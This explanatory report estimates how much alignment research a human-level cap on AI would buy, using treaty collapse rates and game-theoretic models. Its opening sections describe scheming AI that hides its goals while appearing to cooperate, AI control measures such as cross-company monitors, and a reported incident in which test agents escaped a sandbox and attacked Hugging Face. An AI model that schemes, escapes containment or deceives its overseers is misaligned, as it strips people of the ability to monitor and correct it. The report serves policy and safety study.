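# Estimating how much alignment research a human-level cap on AI would buy

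## What the estimate measures and who has proposed such a cap

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. The field exists because developers produce a modern AI model's behaviour through automated training rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical settings, or weights, until the model's outputs score well, and developers can then interpret only fragments of its inner workings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists some remaining problems. Users can craft inputs that get round a model's restrictions, and models exploit unintended shortcuts to a high score or lie to the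 people they work for. An alignment researcher might look for the training data that rewards such shortcuts, build tools for reading what a model is computing, or debate which test would expose a dishonest model.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and some forecasters expect them to succeed within a few years. A human-level cap is a deliberate limit that keeps the most capable AI at about the level of top human experts. Its supporters hope that people, helped by many copies of those expert-level AIs, could use the time the cap provides to learn how to make smarter systems safe. The value of that time depends on how much useful research they would get done, which is what the estimate measures.

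### Why the first failure matters

Alignment researchers learn from the failures of present systems, as engineers in most fields learn from theirs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking exercise when they broke out of their sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack, nobody was hurt, and the incident left evidence that people could study. Outside investigators have since published an account of what the agents did.

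Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, doubts that this sort of learning will keep working as AIs get smarter. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the same month, he described failures that are discovered only after it is too late to fix them. An AI that understands its own situation could notice that its goals differ from the intended ones and covertly pursue its own while appearing to cooperate, for as long as hiding them is useful. This is usually called scheming. If the AI is no smarter than its overseers, it can act openly on its goals and fail, and people can switch it off and find out what happened. A superintelligence's first open attempt might leave nobody able to do that. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only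 at capability levels where humanity could not recover from getting them wrong.

The argument depends on the failure being both hidden and unrecoverable. If failures keep showing up early, as the Hugging Face attack did, or if people could repair the damage from a late one, ordinary trial and error would solve much of the problem and a cap would add little. Opinion on this is badly split. Kokotajlo describes a spectrum that runs from people who think there is no real problem, through people who would fix things as they go or accept a delay of a few months, to his own view that a few months are probably not enough. Some of his reasons for expecting to need more time don't involve scheming. The design of AI systems may change several times on the way to superintelligence, each change may force developers to stop and redo a training run, and safety measures may make an AI slower or more expensive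 to run.

### Why stop at human level

Kokotajlo wants to stop at human level because he thinks AI at that level would be strong enough to do valuable work, including research, and weak enough that people could probably control it with fairly ordinary techniques.

Control here means preventing an AI from doing harm even if its goals are bad. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the AI Futures Project's material, describes what it might involve in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to human monitors, while teams of people and AIs kept attacking the defences to find weaknesses. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence, but Kokotajlo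 says they have a chance at human level, because a human expert can still look at a piece of work and say what the correct behaviour would have been.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a human-level cap is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story, which the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

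The story starts with a deal between the two countries in the late 2020s. They track down the world's AI chips (Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of them) and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They ban any "intelligence explosion", in which AIs take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. Companies publish how they train their models. From the early 2030s both countries raise their ceilings on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. Around 2035 they stop at "top-expert-dominating AI", a system as good as a top human expert at virtually every profession.

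From then on, the AIs almost stop getting cleverer, but the number of copies keeps growing. The governments in the story limit growth in computing power and robots to about one doubling a year, which still multiplies the AI workforce about thirtyfold over five years. Any estimate of the research gained from the cap has to account for this growth in the number of AI researchers.

Kokotajlo described the alignment work as a sequence. Control comes first, because the early AIs will probably have some faults of character, such as occasional dishonesty. Researchers then do fairly ordinary science. They change the training, see how the AI changes, get better at reading its internal states, and if necessary redesign it so that its reasoning stays in text that people can follow. He thinks a couple of years and a huge investment could produce AIs that really are honest as far as anyone can test, though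 nobody could prove that they would stay honest in some strange future situation. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on the harder problem of finding designs whose good behaviour people can prove, or nearly prove. He would expect a decade to be too short for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could do the work in a few years. If it took longer, governments could extend the halt.

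He also reported the objection he hears from people at MIRI, who expect the sequence to fail near its beginning. They think the human decision-makers would approve AIs that only seem aligned, and that everything those AIs then produced would be suspect, however large the workforce.

### Proposals that stop elsewhere

MIRI's own draft agreement, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, aims to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research. It would mainly do this by limiting the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the upper limit. Because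 better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, the draft also restricts research into them. The halt would last until people had solved the critical alignment problems, potentially for decades.

A stop of that kind gains time but gives up research labour. People could go on using existing AI systems, but there would be no expert-level AI researchers, and the speed of alignment research would depend mostly on how many humans did it. A similar trade came up in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies. About ten of these games began with a Plan A-style deal already agreed in outline. In roughly two, as Kokotajlo remembers them, the players cut the computing power for AI development without looking into how the rest was used. Few people could work with the AIs, the AIs did no alignment research themselves, and several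 years passed with little progress. Then a new American administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over. The games are evidence only of what their players find plausible, but a shortage of research labour would slow alignment research outside the games too.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor who had worked on the project for months took an intermediate position, preferring to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. He guessed that in many cases this would buy 15 to 30 years by itself. It would also leave far fewer chips for AI researchers to run on.

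In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks for much less. He wants companies to slow down but explicitly does not want them to halt training. He proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or plot, and studying them would have taught researchers little about systems that could. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, part of the benefit of a cap is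 available well below the level of top human experts.

In a statement published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests placing the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other evaluations. The proposal is much looser than a human-level cap because it gives no dates and does not set the first limit at human level. OpenAI does accept that developers should stop at some level until they can justify going on.

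### What "human level" means in late 2026

AI in late 2026 is far above most people in some fields and unreliable in others. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which few professional programmers could do, and they did it while straying from their assigned task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do alone, has found that the length of the coding tasks they complete has grown exponentially for years, and the newest models exceed what its test can measure. Software engineers still have jobs, but many of those jobs now consist of managing agents that cannot yet work unsupervised. Kokotajlo considers inefficient learning the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier, since AIs need more examples than people do to learn a new task. Amodei thinks progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI now helps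 build its successors.

An uneven profile like this has no single point at which it reaches human level. Plan A requires human-level ability in basically every profession. An AI meets that standard only when its weakest field catches up, and by then it may be well past the experts in its strongest. This is a problem for the control argument, which relies on AIs that cannot break out, because hacking is one of the strong fields. A cap that took effect as soon as AI passed top experts in anything dangerous would be safer, but it would come sooner, and the AI researchers available under it would be less capable. "Human level" therefore covers a range, and where a cap falls in that range changes how much research it makes possible.

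### The formula

The unit is the field-year: the amount of research effort that today's human alignment field puts in over one year. In those units,

field-years bought = D × M × q × r − the useful research that would have happened without a cap.

A student whose exam has moved back by four weeks makes a fair model of it.

- *D*, the duration, is the number of years a cap holds. For the student it is four weeks, provided the university sticks to the new date.
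- *M*, the speed-up, is the number of field-years of research done per calendar year under the cap. The student recruits friends, and each week the group gets through six times what she would normally read, so M is 6.
- *q*, the usable share, is the share of the research that is sound and that people can recognise as sound. Half of the friends' notes are wrong, or are right but look no different to her from the wrong ones. q is a half.
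- *r*, the relevant share, is the share of the sound research that helps with problems specific to superhuman systems. Only a third of the good notes cover chapters that are on the exam, so r is a third.

She does six weeks' worth of reading a week for four weeks, which makes 24 weeks' worth. Half of that is usable, which leaves 12, and a third of the 12 bears on the exam, which leaves 4. She would have done one week's worth of useful reading before the old date anyway, so the postponement gained her 3 weeks' worth.

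Because the factors are multiplied together, a very low value for one can make the whole estimate small even if the others are high. The MIRI objection to Plan A amounts to a claim that q would be close to zero, because if the AIs doing the research were scheming and reviewers could not tell, no value of M would help. M is also easy to overstate, because it measures research done, not labour. Kokotajlo's billion AIs at 100 times human speed would put in 100 billion researcher-years every calendar year, and Alexander speaks of "tens of billions of researcher-years" for the whole effort. Both figures are amounts of labour, and a thousand times the labour need not produce a thousand times the research.

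The size of the subtraction depends on how long it would take to get from expert-level AI to superintelligence in a race, because expert-level AIs would do some alignment research in that time too. If it took three months, and M, q and r were the same with or without a cap, the subtraction would remove only a twentieth of the estimate for a five-year cap. Companies in a real race would probably assign fewer AIs to alignment and check their work less carefully, which would make the subtraction smaller still. But somebody who expects superintelligence to take another twenty years whatever governments do should subtract a great deal.

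The formula starts on the day the cap takes effect, so it does not include the chance that governments adopt one. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen.

Even for Plan A, the value of D is unclear. Superintelligence is delayed by ten years, from 2030 to 2040, but the halt at expert level begins around 2035 and so lasts about five. Alexander writes of roughly ten years' work by the expert-level AIs, which does not fit his own dates of a pause in the mid-2030s and a handover of some government functions to trusted AIs around 2040. He also says that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs asked for time until 2100, they should get it. Five years is the safer reading of the story. A real cap could be shorter or longer, since of the arms agreements he cites, one barely lasted two years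 and another, with its successor, held for decades.

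## Using past moratoria and arms treaties to estimate how long a cap would last

Nobody has capped AI at human level before, so any estimate of D, the number of years a cap holds, has to start from past moratoria and arms treaties. Forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable cases, before adjusting for how the new case differs. For a cap, the useful base rate is the collapse rate, the yearly probability that a cap still in force breaks down. It is more useful than a simpler average lifespan because many of the comparable agreements are still in force, and nobody knows how long they will last.

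### Thirteen past restrictions

The cases below include treaties, informal pledges and national laws. Each duration runs from the date the restriction took effect to its end, or to late 2026 if it is still in force.

| Restriction | Years in force | What it stopped | How it ended, or how it stands | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–36 (13) | Battleship building beyond agreed ratios, among five naval powers | Japan gave notice in 1934 | Yes |
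| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–61 (2.8) | All nuclear tests by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Yes |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963– (63) | Tests in the air, in space and under water | In force; underground tests stayed legal | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– (57) | The spread of nuclear weapons to new states | In force; North Korea left | No |
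| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 (30) | Nationwide defences against missiles | The US withdrew | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA pause | 1974–75 (0.6) | Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists agreed on safety rules | No |
| Commercial whaling moratorium | 1986– (40) | Hunting whales for sale | In force; Norway, Iceland and Japan resumed hunting | No |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 (31) | US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating | Yes |
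| START and New START | 1994–2026 (30, with a gap) | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons above set numbers | New START expired with no successor | Yes |
| Germline editing bans | 1999– (27) | Changes to human DNA that children would inherit | In force | No |
| Human cloning bans | 2001– (26) | Creating a cloned human being | In force | No |
| US gain-of-function pause | 2014–17 (3.2) | New federal money for work that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | The government wrote review rules | No |
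| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–18 (2.3) | Iranian nuclear work beyond agreed limits | The US withdrew | Yes |

Cloning and germline editing have no single worldwide ban, so the table uses the dates of two Council of Europe conventions, which bind only the countries that ratified them. Many other countries have their own laws. The START entry combines two treaties. The first was signed in 1991, after nine years of preparation according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. New START replaced it fourteen months later and expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last remaining nuclear arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

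Plan A's supporters also cite START. In *Executive summary*, the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 quotes their argument against stopping AI altogether, which is that treaties cannot last forever and that the START treaties "fell apart after thirty years". That is a reasonable argument against a permanent ban, but thirty years would be more than enough for a cap planned to last five or ten.

### Pauses, bans and deals between rivals

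The gene-splicing pause began in July 1974, when a group of biologists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk. The US gain-of-function pause, which began in 2014, ended similarly, once officials had written a procedure for reviewing dangerous experiments. In both cases, a committee could meet the condition for restarting, and breaking the pause offered little reward. A biologist who ignored the 1974 request would have gained a few months' lead but angered colleagues, and the US government could enforce its own pause by withholding funding.

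Governments wrote the bans on cloning and germline editing as standing prohibitions, with no condition for ending them, and few people have pressed hard to lift them. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. Temporary measures can also turn into permanent ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended operations at its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. It never restarted them, and it closed its last reactors in 2023.

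An AI cap might drift in the same direction. It would end once people know how to make smarter systems safe, but if a scheming AI can hide its goals under close examination, nobody may ever be able to show that this condition is met. If governments extended the cap at every review, it could last for decades.

A human-level cap resembles the recombinant DNA pause in purpose, since both stop work until people know how to continue safely. But the biologists of 1974 trusted one another, worked in the open and were not military rivals. A cap would have to hold between two governments that distrust each other and could each gain a great deal by going further than the other. Arms agreements are therefore better evidence of how a cap would end. Most of them ended when one side decided it no longer wanted to be bound.

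In all three American withdrawals, the president who withdrew had not made the agreement. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon had signed. Donald Trump left the INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan had signed, and the Iran deal, which Barack Obama's government had negotiated. A five-year cap would have to survive at least one American presidential election, and a ten-year cap at least two.

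### From a collapse rate to an expected duration

Suppose that a cap has a planned term of T years and that its collapse rate, h, is the same in every year. The chance that it is still in force after t years is then e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over the whole planned term gives the average number of years the cap would last:

expected duration = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h.

With a rate of 10% a year and a planned term of ten years, the chance that the cap is still in force is about 90% after one year, 82% after two, 61% after five and 37% after ten. Averaging the chances at the start and end of each year and adding up the ten results gives an expected duration of 6.3 years, which matches the formula.

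| Collapse rate | Chance of lasting ten years | Expected years, planned 5 | Expected years, planned 10 | Expected years, planned 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 4.8 | 9.1 | 16.5 |
| 5% | 61% | 4.4 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| 10% | 37% | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 14% | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

(Strictly, a constant rate of 10% means a yearly probability of 9.5%, because the rate applies continuously. The gap is tiny beside the uncertainty about h.)

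A longer agreed term T adds less to a cap's expected duration as the rate h rises, because the expected duration can never exceed 1/h. At a 20% rate that limit is five years, and governments that sign up for twenty years get about seven months more, on average, than governments that sign up for ten. At 2% they get more than seven extra years. Lowering h therefore extends a fragile cap far more than raising T does.

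The length of a cap can also vary widely around these averages. At 10%, the planned ten-year cap has a 37% chance of running its full course and a 39% chance of ending within five years. An early collapse loses a disproportionate share of the research, because the number of AI researchers in a plan like Plan A grows every year and the final years are the most productive. Multiplying an average D by an average M therefore somewhat overestimates the research gained. A careful estimate would add up the research year by year, weighting each year by the chance that the cap is still in place.

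### Agreements that have not ended yet

Six of the thirteen restrictions collapsed, after an average of 18 years. The other seven did not, and leaving them out would badly distort the estimate because the 18-year average includes only restrictions that failed.

A much larger sample has the same problem. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* followed 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded with other countries between 1982 and 2012. Of these, 20% had gone out of force, after 7.3 years on average. That average underestimates how long American agreements last, because it leaves out the 80% still in force and includes only agreements that ended within the few decades he observed. The surviving agreements are right-censored, meaning that each one's lifetime has a known minimum but no known maximum.

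The remedy is to count years instead of lifetimes. Every agreement contributes the years it has been in force, whether or not it has ended, and only the collapses count against it:

collapse rate = number of collapses / total years in force.

Nyarko's data contain 129,518 yearly observations and roughly 1,600 endings, or about 1.2% a year. The thirteen restrictions were in force for about 326 years in total, with six collapses, or 1.8% a year.

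The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses ended because people had finished the work the pauses were meant to allow, which is how a cap should end. Their years therefore belong in the total, but their endings do not count as collapses. Counting them as collapses would raise the collapse rate to 2.5%.

New START is harder to classify because it expired on a date set in its own text, without a withdrawal. Expiry does not always end a treaty's limits in practice. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers for five years, and according to UCSD's *Brief History of Arms Control Agreements* it expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep to its limits. New START had no formal replacement. If a cap expired with the alignment work unfinished and no renewal agreed, the effect on research would be the same as a withdrawal, so the table counts New START as a collapse.

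### How the choice of cases changes the answer

At a collapse rate of 1.8% a year, a ten-year cap would have an expected duration of more than nine years. But that rate is low largely because it includes restrictions that nobody badly wanted to break, such as those on human cloning, which offers no military advantage and has few customers. Leaving out the biological cases and whaling gives eight arms agreements with a total of 229 years in force and six collapses, or 2.6% a year.

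Most of those years come from the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The test ban allowed underground testing, which the United States and the Soviet Union continued for almost three more decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while five countries kept theirs. Neither treaty stopped a leading power from doing what it most wanted to do, whereas a cap on AI would. Excluding the two treaties leaves six collapses over 109 years, a rate of 5.5% per year.

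That figure has a bias of its own, since all six of the remaining cases have ended. It also rests on very little data. Even if the six were a fair sample and independent of one another, six collapses in 109 years would be compatible with any true rate between about 2% and 12% a year.

The six cases offer a check on the assumption of a constant failure rate. The test moratorium and the Iran deal failed within three years, and the other four lasted more than ten. If a planned ten-year cap had failed when each of these did, it would have lasted 7.5 years on average, compared with 7.7 years from the formula at 5.5% a year. For a five-year cap, the cases give 4.2 years and the formula gives 4.4. Six cases are too few to expect such close agreement, but it suggests that assuming a constant rate doesn't distort the estimates much.

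Fame also biases the list, because people remember treaties that ended in a crisis and forget dull ones that worked. In 1817 the United States and Britain agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, and the agreement is still in force. Adding it would contribute 209 years without a collapse and cut the 5.5% rate to 1.9%. One could object that the two countries stopped being rivals long ago, but that is one way a treaty can survive. Lists probably also omit voluntary pledges that everyone ignored within a month, which would bias the rate in the other direction.

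Many proposed arms agreements never came about, but this more familiar selection effect matters less here. D leaves out the chance that governments adopt a cap, so the right comparison is with agreements that took effect, which are naturally the ones both sides wanted at the time. One that failed was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a blog review of Plan A, treats the long wait for a real nuclear deal after that as grounds for concern, but that wait bears on whether governments adopt a cap, which D leaves out.

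### What studies of arms treaties add

There is no large study of how long technological restraint lasts, but two pieces of work look at arms control as a class. In her master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) compared 29 agreements that had come into force since 1945. She classed an agreement as long-lived if it had lasted more than 24 years, a threshold based on the spread of the data, and looked for features that the long-lived agreements shared. Agreements were more often long-lived if they had at least one nuclear-armed member, a body to settle disputes or, to her surprise, no arrangements for verifying compliance, whether by inspectors, satellites or other means.

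The result is a weak guide to collapse rates. The seven agreements that fitted her model worst had all come into force in 1997 or later, so none was more than 24 years old when she wrote in 2021. The yes-or-no coding penalized them for being young, and Budlong suggests that future work should use a hazard model, which would estimate a rate, as above. She also treated an agreement with a successor as still in force. START therefore counted as a survivor, but five years later it would have counted as ended under the same rule.

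Budlong's finding about verification matters for another reason. She measured how long agreements lasted, and she notes that this differs from whether states obeyed them. States may stay in an agreement that others are breaking, and without inspections no state has an official reason to leave. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, has been in force since 1975, but it did little to restrain the Soviet Union, a founding member that ran an enormous secret weapons programme for much of that time.

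D counts only the years in which the cap holds back the most capable AI, and legal dates overstate that period. New START inspections stopped in 2020, when the pandemic began, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The moratorium on commercial whaling still stands, but Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to do the same. The countries that most want to hunt whales are now hunting them. Similarly, D would end if the United States or China opted out of an AI cap, even if a hundred other governments stayed in.

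Any cap between rivals would depend heavily on verification, and the recent record of verified agreements is poor. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms agreements dating from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, the 2000s produced none, and the 2010s produced only two, including New START. They think verified agreements need an unusual moment, when rivals feel highly vulnerable to each other but trust each other enough to let inspectors in.

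If they are right, the six collapses are less independent than the arithmetic assumes. The ABM, INF and START agreements all involved the same two countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a catalogue of treaties, describes progress on such agreements as dependent on the state of the wider relationship. Because these three treaties decayed along with one relationship, they are closer to one and a half independent observations than to three. The range for h should therefore be wider than 2% to 12%.

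Nyarko's main finding was that agreements the US Senate approved as formal treaties, by a two-thirds majority, lasted significantly longer than those presidents made by other routes, even after he controlled for subject and partner country. He attributes this to the political difficulty of getting a treaty through the Senate, which only a committed government will take on. The Iran deal never went to the Senate as a treaty, and the case studies in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) note that American withdrawal undermined it. A cap that a president announced at a summit would be quicker to get, but probably easier for the next president to drop.

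### Objections to the comparison

Some critics think arms control is the wrong model altogether. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a government has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. The historical record mostly supports him. Of the four withdrawals in the table, only the American exit from the INF Treaty was mainly a response to the other side's cheating. Perfect inspections would not have kept Japan in the naval treaty, which it left because it wanted a fleet equal to the American and British ones, or the United States in the ABM Treaty, which it left because it wanted missile defences.

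Friedman also points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would all have their own interests and leverage in any deal about AI. Most of the nuclear treaties needed only two governments to agree. A deal with more parties may have more ways to fail, although a two-party treaty ends if either party leaves.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, makes a different complaint, that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. Trade rules differ from arms limits, and a government that evades a tariff clause might behave differently about something it believes could kill everyone. Still, the behaviour NIPP describes would leave a cap formally in force but only partly observed, as happened in the whaling and bioweapons cases.

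Optimists' favorite comparison is human cloning. Plan A describes a version of a full pause in which AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, making progress at least ten times slower. Bayesian Investor doubts that such a taboo would work, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be much fuzzier than it is for cloning, and enforcing it would take intrusive surveillance. A human-level cap makes that problem worse in one respect, since vast amounts of legitimate AI research would continue alongside the forbidden kind.

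### A rate to start from

Plan A does not rely on the taboo or on START. According to hardlyworking1, it holds that even a well-run full pause would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. For the agreement Plan A proposes, Friedman reports an estimate of roughly 48% that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That corresponds to a constant rate of 6.5% a year, from h = −ln(1 − 0.48)/10, and gives 7.3 expected years out of a planned ten. The rate for collapse alone would be somewhat lower, since the 48% also includes serious impairment.

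That is close to the 5.5% from the six failed arms agreements, but the match is only weak confirmation because the people who made the estimate knew the same history. A starting failure rate of about 5% a year seems fair for a cap that binds rival powers on something they want. At that rate, a cap planned for five years would last 4.4 years on average, and one planned for ten would last 7.9. Someone who gives more weight to the long-lived treaties could defend 2%, and someone who expects a cap to look like the Iran deal could defend 10% or more. These rates don't account for how AI itself would change the pressure on the parties to break the cap.

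## Adjusting the duration for what is particular to AI

The starting rate of about 5% a year comes from agreements about warships, missiles and warheads. An AI cap would differ because what it forbids would get easier to build while the cap was in force. Chips would keep improving and factories would keep making them, so a government that broke the cap in the fifth year could move much faster than one that broke it in the first.

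A forecaster can allow for such differences by raising or lowering the rate and recalculating the expected duration. This still assumes the same rate every year, which is doubtful because computing power is growing.

### Compute as a pressure on the cap

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, calculates how large the effect could be. Under Plan A, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A breakout in 2033 would then run 25 times faster than one in 2030, and a breakout in 2040 about 600 times faster, so a process that would take a year in 2030 might take a day in 2040. A cheater could also immediately adopt every published algorithm that governments had banned companies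 from using. Each side would know this about the other and so have a reason to move first.

Most of that growth comes before the cap. By the time Plan A stops at expert level, around 2035, compute is growing by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or one doubling every one to three years. At the middle of that range, compute grows tenfold over a five-year cap and a breakout becomes about five times faster. That is much less alarming than 600, but the pressure still rises every year.

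### "Agreements Have a Clock"

Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this pressure into dates. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while they continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead. The follower can cheat by carrying on in secret, and it advances both through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already developed. If its own research moves at a constant speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month, the follower draws level after

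catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but less as the gap narrows. A follower six months behind therefore needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. The leader has those twelve months to discover the cheating and restart.

In the example, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so *a* doubles every year. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later takes less time to close it.

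The shrinking window makes the agreement harder to police. Gan gives each government a score of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it keeps pausing while the other advances. If the other side catches a cheat in time, both race and the cheat scores 1.0. Cheating therefore no longer raises a government's expected score once the chance of getting caught within the window reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. If monitoring uncovers a secret programme at a rate of *m* a month, the chance of catching it over a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so a shorter window needs a higher *m*. Monitoring lowers each country's score by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, which is what it gains from pausing instead of racing.

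| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Score for pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

When the last column falls below 1.0, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window reaches 6.9 months, both governments would rather race than keep pausing. Gan's months are therefore the last dates at which both sides still find the pause worthwhile, given the chosen numbers. He says they are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Governments could start racing before that date, or stay in an agreement after it out of habit or caution.

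Gan also tries committing both countries to the same amount of safety research. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the pause's score from 2.5 to 2.6. This small rise keeps the pause worthwhile until month 25.5, because it makes cheating less tempting and governments willing to pay more for monitoring.

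| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| Rivals are equal, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

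### How far to trust the months

The assumption about compute matters a great deal. For equal rivals, Gan gives a formula for the last month, where *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research speed, Δ is the lead that would be decisive and *w* is the shortest window that both sides will pay to police:

last month = ln[(e^(*γ*Δ) − 1) / (e^(*γw*) − 1)] / *γ*.

With Δ at 12 and *w* at 6.9, his growth rate gives month 12.4. Plan A's slower growth gives about month 22 if compute doubles every year and month 60 if it doubles every three years. A five-year cap might therefore pass this test for all five years or fail it in the second, depending on how much new compute the governments allow.

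The six-month lag looks about right for now. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, thinks they could help lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would lengthen the window. Plan A would shorten it, because it makes algorithms public and by 2040 leaves China with 20% of the world's compute against America's 35%. In Gan's variants, a follower with half the leader's compute that keeps pace through its own research catches up in six months, which is too short for the pause to be worth keeping even at the start.

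Both countries in the example also freeze their AI at a lower level than a human-level cap would, when it can automate the engineering side of AI research but is still well short of top human experts. In Gan's calibration, research at top-expert level runs ten times as fast on the same compute. A breakout from a human-level cap would presumably be faster too, but the model's scale ends at that level, so it can't be used to estimate how much faster.

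The estimate also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan treats the follower as having won once it overtakes the frozen leader, even though a leader that restarted after the full 36 months would still reach top-expert AI first. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation by the AI Futures Project in which a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Gan's follower is hardly better equipped, since its own research is worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute, though it also copies from the leader. The answers differ so much mainly because catching up with a stationary rival is far easier than reaching superintelligence. A government that fears only superintelligence therefore has years to respond, rather than the months it would have if it feared any foreign lead.

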